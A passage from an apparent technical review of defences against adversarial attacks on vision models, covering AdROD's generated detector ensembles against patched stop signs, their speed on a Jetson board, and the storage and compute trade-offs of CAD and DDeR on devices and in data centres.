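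A standard hypernetwork would make the problem worse. It needs 635 million weights to generate the roughly seven million weights of the detector YOLO-small, which is as much as storing 88 detectors. AdROD instead keeps one trained detector and generates a low-rank correction, BA, to each layer it changes, in the same form as DDeR's experts. With four rows in A and four columns in B, the generator needs about 10 million weights, or 1.6% of the standard size. The generator and the original detector together have about 17 million weights, compared with 72 million for ten separate detectors. By this calculation, generating the models takes less storage than keeping them once there are three or more.

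Wu and colleagues found that the smaller generator also trained better, with a detection loss 45.9% lower than the standard generator's. The rank of four was a compromise, because rank one badly reduced the detectors' accuracy, rank 32 gave the highest accuracy but less robustness, and rank 64 made training unstable.

Varying only the weights left the detectors too similar. In an ablation with stop signs, a patch fooled the plain detector in 72.8% of cases and an ensemble with varied weights in 61.3%. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, using a different order for each detector, and each detector learns from images shuffled in its own order. With both kinds of variation, the patch's success rate fell to 19.5%.

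The complete system, which runs ten generated detectors on each frame, is slightly less accurate than the plain detector when there is no attack. It scored 0.541 on a standard detection measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.562 for the plain detector. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the system except the random numbers in use. The best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time, so knowing the design helped the attacker only moderately.

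Generating detectors does not reduce the work at test time. Each generated detector takes about as long to run as the plain one, and creating its weights adds 17% of the plain detector's running time. The table gives speeds on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The number of detectors in the last row is calculated from the average running time.

| Mode | Generated detectors per frame | Time per frame, relative to the plain detector | Frames per second |
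|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 0 | 1 | 66.9 |
| Always on | 10 | 13.1 | 5.4 |
| On demand, no attack | 0 | 1.03 | 68.7 |
| On demand, under attack | about 3.3 | 5.1 | 13.9 |

(The on-demand mode can't really be faster than the plain detector, so the difference between 66.9 and 68.7 is presumably measurement noise.)

The on-demand mode follows each object from frame to frame. If one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system starts the generated detectors one at a time and stops as soon as they find it again. In an outdoor test with a patched stop sign, the attack succeeded 5.8% of the time in this mode and 2.5% with the ensemble always on. Between eight and four metres from the sign, the attack fooled the plain detector in every frame.

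The delay matters more at higher speeds. In a simulation at 40 km/h, the on-demand mode occasionally missed a stop sign altogether, more often when the cameras' software ran only five to ten times per second. The always-on mode missed none, but the simulation ran it at those rates regardless of how long its computation took. On the Jetson, the full ensemble processes 5.4 frames per second, well short of the ten needed to meet a 100-millisecond deadline.

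A classifier that receives unrelated photographs can't use this trigger, because it has no previous frame to compare with. It would have to rely on a gate that judges each image separately, which an attacker can try to fool.

### Devices and data centres

Judged only on memory and compute, CAD and DDeR are good candidates for phones, cameras and other devices. The defender can train centrally and send each device only what has changed. For CAD, that is the new output weights, which take 25 KB per attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 MB on ImageNet-100. The prototypes don't have to be sent because they are needed only for training. For DDeR, all 58,000 learnable parameters would fit in about 230 KB. With Premium CAD, the defender would have to send a new 139 MB network and an updated gate every time.

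The backbone still sets a minimum for memory and compute. A device has to store and run two WideResNets for CAD, or CLIP's image model for DDeR, and running a second network doubles the energy used per image. AdROD's on-demand mode handles this better because it adds almost no computation until something suspicious happens.

However, anyone who owns a device can try to extract its weights, and if they succeed, a gray-box attacker becomes a white-box one. CAD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40 percentage points lower when the attacker could see its two main networks, so although it takes the fewest resources to update, it is a poor choice for hardware in an attacker's hands. AdROD suits such hardware better in principle because its protection depends on random numbers that the device draws afresh, but its tests cover only visible patterns that hide objects.

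In a data centre, the defender can keep the weights private and limit how many queries each user makes. Storage hardly matters, because even premium CAD's networks and images would take up only about 2.5 GB after nine attacks. Computation per image matters much more, because a service that runs ten networks on every image needs about ten times as many processors as one that runs a single network. The defender therefore has good reason to add a hard router or to run the extra networks only on suspicious images. Training time is a smaller concern, since the service trains only once per update. A data centre that can spare 61 hours for retraining could protect users with the sequentially updated network until the stronger one is ready.
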